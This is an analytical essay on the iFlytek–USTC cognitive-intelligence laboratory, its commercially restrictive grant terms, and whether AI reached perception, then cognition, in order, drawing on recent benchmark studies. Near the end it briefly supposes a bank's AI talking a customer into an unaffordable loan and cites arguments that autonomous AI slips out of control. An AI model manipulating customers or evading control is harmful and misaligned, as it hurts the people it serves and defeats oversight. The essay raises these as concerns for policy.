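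The research at USTC centres on Chen Enhong, a professor who works on machine learning, data mining, education and recommendation systems. The online guide treats his group and the laboratory as more or less the same thing. It lists ten USTC academics and Hu Guoping, who runs research at iFlytek and is an adjunct professor at USTC, where he may supervise doctoral students. A student can therefore take a degree at a public university under iFlytek's head of research. This is perhaps the most practical part of the arrangement, since people who work in both places can easily carry ideas between them.

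The group's stated directions are cognitive computing and understanding, building knowledge and reasoning with it, and systems that learn and evolve by themselves. These match the theoretical half of the 2017 mandate almost point by point. The members' individual specialities are narrower. Three of the academics list education, but nobody lists law or medicine, so the work in those two fields probably takes place at iFlytek. Nobody lists linguistics, psychology or neuroscience, although in 2017 iFlytek promised deep research into the mechanisms of human language and reasoning. Hu Guoping's field is speech, which ranks one level below cognitive intelligence in Liu's scheme.

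### Grants to outside researchers

The laboratory also pays researchers elsewhere through what it calls open projects. Its standard grant agreement of May 2023 covers two-year projects, with payments at the start, after a progress report and at the end. The laboratory manages the project, but iFlytek is the legal party to the contract. The researchers must meet or work with the company's side at least once, and produce a paper in a good journal or conference or another result, such as a book or patent. Any patent must name iFlytek as an owner.

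Both sides own the results, but the researchers may use them only for the research itself, while iFlytek may use, sell and license them. Researchers who commercialise or license their own work must hand over everything they earned from it and repay the grant, plus a 20% penalty. For example, a university team that writes a program to find mistakes in pupils' algebra may publish a paper about the program, but may not license it to another education company and probably could not release the code as open source.

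Two smaller clauses show how commercial the arrangement is. The researchers must invoice their grant as a "technical service fee", with 3% value-added tax. Both parties must keep the contract's existence confidential, which is odd, since every paper has to acknowledge the grant. iFlytek may have adapted an ordinary supplier contract.

The 2026 call for education projects from the laboratory (认知智能全国重点实验室) ties the research to iFlytek even more closely. Its rules require every project to build on iFlytek's education products or services. If the laboratory pays the full cost, the results must also be good enough for iFlytek to use in a product of its choice. Researchers who bring some or all of their own money have more freedom, but they must still produce a report and publish a paper in a leading Chinese journal.

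Some of the topics are closer to product development or school management than to cognition. One grant funds research on digital change in schools and on how head teachers can govern well, and includes designing a training course with at least two sample lessons. Another pays for a system for labelling secondary-school maths problems, which iFlytek needs for a program that writes new problems. Each grant is worth 50,000 yuan.

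A third grant of the same size does address cognition. Its aim is a way to classify the causes of pupils' errors in mathematics under knowledge, thinking, behaviour and environment. For example, a pupil who writes that 3(x + 2) equals 3x + 2 may not know that the 3 multiplies both terms. She may also know the rule but not see that it applies, or have skipped a step, or have been distracted by a noisy room. A program would need a model of how the pupil thinks to distinguish these cases, so the problem closely fits the laboratory's original purpose.

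iFlytek applies a similar rule outside the laboratory. The 2025 guide to a university innovation fund that the company runs with a research centre of the education ministry also requires applicants to use the technology on offer, and it pays 50,000 to 250,000 yuan in cash. On this evidence the state laboratory treats outside education researchers much as iFlytek does under its own name, and at the lower end of the pay scale.

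### Who sets the questions

A company can offer a laboratory resources that few universities have. In 2022 iFlytek spent 3.36 billion yuan on research and development and employed 9,281 people in that work. Its products are also used in schools across the country, so a theory of pupils' errors could be tested on real homework within months. A university group would first have to find the schools, build the software and persuade teachers to use it. For such problems, the arrangement is probably good for the public as well as for iFlytek, provided that the laboratory publishes its research.

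It works much less well for finding out whether the products do any good. The 2026 call includes studies of how well regional education platforms work and how AI affects pupils' learning, but the seller pays for this research and researchers must base it on the seller's products. If a team found that pupils learned just as much from a printed workbook, the finding would be valuable to schools, but it is hard to see how iFlytek could adopt it in a product, as the rules require for full funding. Even if nobody suppresses anything, researchers who expect such a result are less likely to apply.

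Sales also affect which parts of the mandate get attention. According to iFlytek's 2024 report, education brought in 7.2 billion yuan that year, or 31% of the company's revenue. That was about ten times what it earned from either medicine or its work for courts and other legal bodies. This helps explain why education has its own call and is the only one of the six fields among the USTC academics' specialities.

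USTC could counterbalance iFlytek. Its academics need publications that other scientists respect, and Chen and at least three of his colleagues have won competitive national awards for younger scientists, so they do not depend on iFlytek alone. The grants in the education call are also too small to redirect a large research group. But the university's stake in iFlytek makes it a weaker check, and its influence over the laboratory's agenda is hard to judge because the terms of the partnership are unclear. The laboratory could cheaply fix the worst of the problem by reserving a few fully funded grants for independent evaluations, without requiring that iFlytek be able to use the results.

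## Whether AI has developed in this order

As an account of AI in general, the three-level scheme consists of three claims: that the levels are different kinds of ability, that machines reach them in order, and that language is the core of the highest one. Each could be true without the others, and the claim about language has held up best.

### Are the levels distinct?

Many machines have one ability and lack the rest. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person but cannot recognise anything. A speech recogniser of 2015 could transcribe "the bank is closed" but could not tell whether the speaker meant a branch or a riverside path. The three levels give people who build or buy such machines the words they need to describe these differences.

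AlphaGo is harder to classify. Hu Yu puts it under computation in his account to Huawei, but Liu's account in the Boao Forum's briefing, which stresses deep neural networks, would put it at least partly under perception.

AlphaGo's design explains the disagreement. One network processed the board much as an image-recognition program processes a photograph, and picked out a few promising moves. Another estimated who was winning. A search then tried out sequences of moves and replies, and the program chose the move that did best in them. The search is computation and the networks resemble perception, while weighing an opponent's replies before acting is close to what people call thinking, so AlphaGo doesn't fit any single level. Older chess programs fit the bottom level well because they relied on exhaustive search, as Hong Xiaowen of Microsoft, who sat on the same panel as Liu, pointed out.

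One can defend the scheme by treating the levels as parts of a machine instead of types of machine, which is reasonable and roughly how Liu described robots in March 2026. But if a program from 2016 already had parts at two or three levels, it means little to say that AI has moved from one level to the next.

The bottom level has a problem of its own. Li Guojie (2025), in *Historic Breakthroughs and Great Challenges in Intelligent Computing Technology*, writes that all machine intelligence so far has basically been "computed". Li, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also quotes the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who argues that attempts to build human knowledge into machines stalled, and that the breakthroughs came from search and learning on a large scale. If so, much of the progress in cognition came from adding more computation. (Li does not think that computation in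 the classical sense explains everything. An ordinary program's ability is fixed, he says, whereas a learning system's grows.)

Perception and cognition may also be less distinct than they seem. Li mentions a 2024 hypothesis that neural networks trained on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, converge on a shared statistical model of the world. If this is right, a network trained on photographs and one trained on books learn some of the same things. This is still only a hypothesis, and the levels remain useful as labels for tasks.

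### Did machines reach them in order?

The dates of the main breakthroughs support iFlytek's account. Li puts the breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, when a neural network did startlingly well in the ImageNet contest. He puts the breakthrough in language in June 2020, when OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that could chat, write articles and translate. Between the two, iFlytek made a good forecast in its 2015 share plan, writing that deep neural networks had made speech and image recognition good enough for practical use and offered a new approach to language and reasoning.

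Conversation of a sort did come earlier. Yuan Hui, who runs the Chinese chatbot company Xiaoi, told the Boao audience about a man who exchanged 1,296 sentences with the company's chatbot, first released in 2004, without noticing that it was a machine. But people had supplied the chatbot's answers, so the exchange is weak evidence of machine understanding.

Large language models learned to reason largely from text, without first mastering sight, which is a problem for the idea that AI climbs through levels that each rest on the one below. GPT-3 learned from text alone, though many models now take in pictures as well. Text contains proofs, recipes, legal arguments and worked sums, and a model is better at predicting the next line of a worked sum if it can follow the working. Developers later trained models further on problems whose answers a computer can check, and rewarded successful attempts.

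AI models still haven't quite mastered perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

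The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and miscounting objects. Extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. Cutting the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reduced its score for consistently correct answers by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions, but by only 3.1 points on vision.

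People were most accurate on vision questions and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following ones, while the models were best at mathematics and worst at vision.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in the same month. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Kelly and colleagues cite Levent Alpöge's version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If cognition rested on perception, AI should not have been able to help settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics while leading models still miscounted mugs.

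The exam exaggerates how often models fail in everyday use, because it includes only questions that at least one model had got wrong. About 58% of the questions include a picture, so visual mistakes were bound to be common. An AI model sorted the mistakes by cause, although a second model arrived at almost the same share. The description "easy for people" is also only roughly true, since individual volunteers, working without calculators or other tools, got only 91% of the original questions right. The gap is narrowing among the best models, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scoring 90% for consistency on vision and 98% on mathematics. Even so, the weakness is in perception, the level that AI had supposedly finished first.

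The same experiment does support the first claim. If more thinking corrects a sum but not a count of mugs, then perception and reasoning differ in some way, even inside one network.

iFlytek's best reply is that the scheme describes when products became useful, and was never meant as a law of development. A dictation program can be worth buying long before machines hear as well as people do. On this reading the order is mostly right, and the 2015 wording about a threshold of practical use fits it. Driving is an exception, because iFlytek filed it under perception. By August 2024, Li reports, generative AI services in China had more than 600 million registered users, while driverless taxis were still running in only some cities. The modest reading also has a price, because a record of which products sold first can't tell a company what to research next.

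### Is language the core of cognition?

Hu told Huawei that logical reasoning and complex decisions depend on people's mastery of language and on how they express knowledge. Building AI on this idea was a gamble at the time, but it succeeded. A single network trained on text can now translate, write software, answer medical questions and explain a proof. None of the other approaches of 2015 led to anything so general.

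Cognition includes more than language. Crows drop nuts onto roads for cars to crack, and some wait for the traffic to stop before they fetch the nuts. This takes some planning and a grasp of cause and effect, but no language. AlphaGo also planned without language. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from data about molecules, and its makers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

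Fluency also turned out to be easier than Hu expected. Models wrote smooth prose years before they could reason dependably, and they still sometimes write fluently while reasoning badly. In 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, a model solved the familiar version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, instead of reading what the question said. If a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds all of them, a model that makes this mistake will fluently explain why the farmer needs seven crossings, although one is enough.

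Language was probably the main route by which machines acquired cognition, because text is plentiful and people have written down much of their reasoning. This claim is weaker than Hu's but explains more of what happened.

### The four examples from 2015

iFlytek's 2015 plan named four typical systems of the cognitive stage. A decade later, AI in general has done very well at one of them and unevenly at the others.

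**Answering exam questions.** Language models now score above 90% on MMLU, a widely used test of school and university subjects (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built a much harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, because MMLU could no longer tell the best models apart. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) checked 99 of the new exam's physics questions closely and found 16 whose official answer was wrong or physically impossible, so a model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong.

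The evidence on marking essays is less clear, since Hu's figures from Jiangsu predate large language models. *Humanity's First Exam* provides some newer, incidental evidence, because an AI model marked all of its nearly 59,000 answers. When another company's model reviewed the answers marked wrong, it flagged only 3% as possibly deserving credit. But these were short answers with a key, and AI models agreed less on looser judgements. One AI judge classed 40% of the failures as near misses, while a second classed 32% that way. Marking an essay is much more like identifying near misses than checking a number. AI can probably mark factual answers well, but there is less reason to trust it with essays.

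Answering a customer's question is now routine for a language model, but carrying out a request is harder. If a customer wants to return two of three items and have the refund put on another card, the program has to confirm her identity, check the shop's rules and change the order, and any mistake means the request fails. Kelly and colleagues reviewed tests of this kind of work and found that leading models often fail to complete tasks with many steps, and that consistency has improved more slowly than accuracy. Several of these tests date from 2024 and 2025, so they may understate what the newest models can do.

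Language models have textbook medical knowledge, as DeepSeek's results on China's licensing exam suggest. It is less certain how well they diagnose patients without a doctor. A patient who describes the same pain in different words should get the same diagnosis, but *Humanity's First Exam* gives some reason to worry that this might not happen. When one of the twelve best models failed any one of four near-identical questions, it usually answered the other three correctly every time. None of the questions was about medicine, so this is only a warning, but it is a good reason to keep a doctor in charge.

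### Self-directed learning

iFlytek's definition of cognition also includes learning and improving on one's own. Machines can now do this in a narrow sense. A Go program can play against itself, and a language model can practise on problems that a computer marks. In both cases the machine finds methods that nobody showed it. Li wrote in January 2025 that large models imitate existing knowledge and do not explore new knowledge. The mathematics of 2026 has overtaken that judgement.

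Machines have not reached this stage in the fuller sense. A pupil who keeps losing marks on fractions can notice the weakness, find some exercises and still know the method next year. Developers usually choose a language model's training problems and decide what counts as success. The model can use a correction later in the same conversation, but the correction usually doesn't change the underlying network until its developers train it again. At Boao, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described the final aim as AI that does its own programming. AI now helps with research on AI. Kelly and colleagues, for example, used Google's Gemini for coding and data analysis in their study, though people designed the exam.

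Li notes that developers increasingly train models on text and images produced by other models. He worries that this could lead to a disaster like mad cow disease, which spread when farmers gave cattle feed made from other cattle.

### What the scheme leaves out

The three levels rank abilities. They do not cover a machine's goals, how often it fails, or whether people can stop it.

An AI program's level of intelligence, whether perceptual or cognitive, doesn't determine its goals. A bank's program can use the same language understanding to explain a loan clearly or to talk a customer into one she can't afford. Moving from perception to cognition makes the program better at either task.

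Reliability is also separate from a model's level in iFlytek's scheme, and small differences in accuracy grow when a model must be right repeatedly. A program that is right 97% of the time will get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the gap grew to 29.4 points. Both models would be on the same level of the scheme, but a hospital choosing between them would care a lot about the difference.

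The most serious omission is control, because self-directed learning, which iFlytek lists as an achievement, can make AI harder to control. Li argues that "autonomous" and "out of control" are almost synonyms, and that anyone who wants a truly autonomous system has to give up on controlling it completely. He would limit both autonomy and control. For the most dangerous cases, he wants explicit bans on building certain autonomous systems, with strong oversight like that for nuclear weapons and gene editing.
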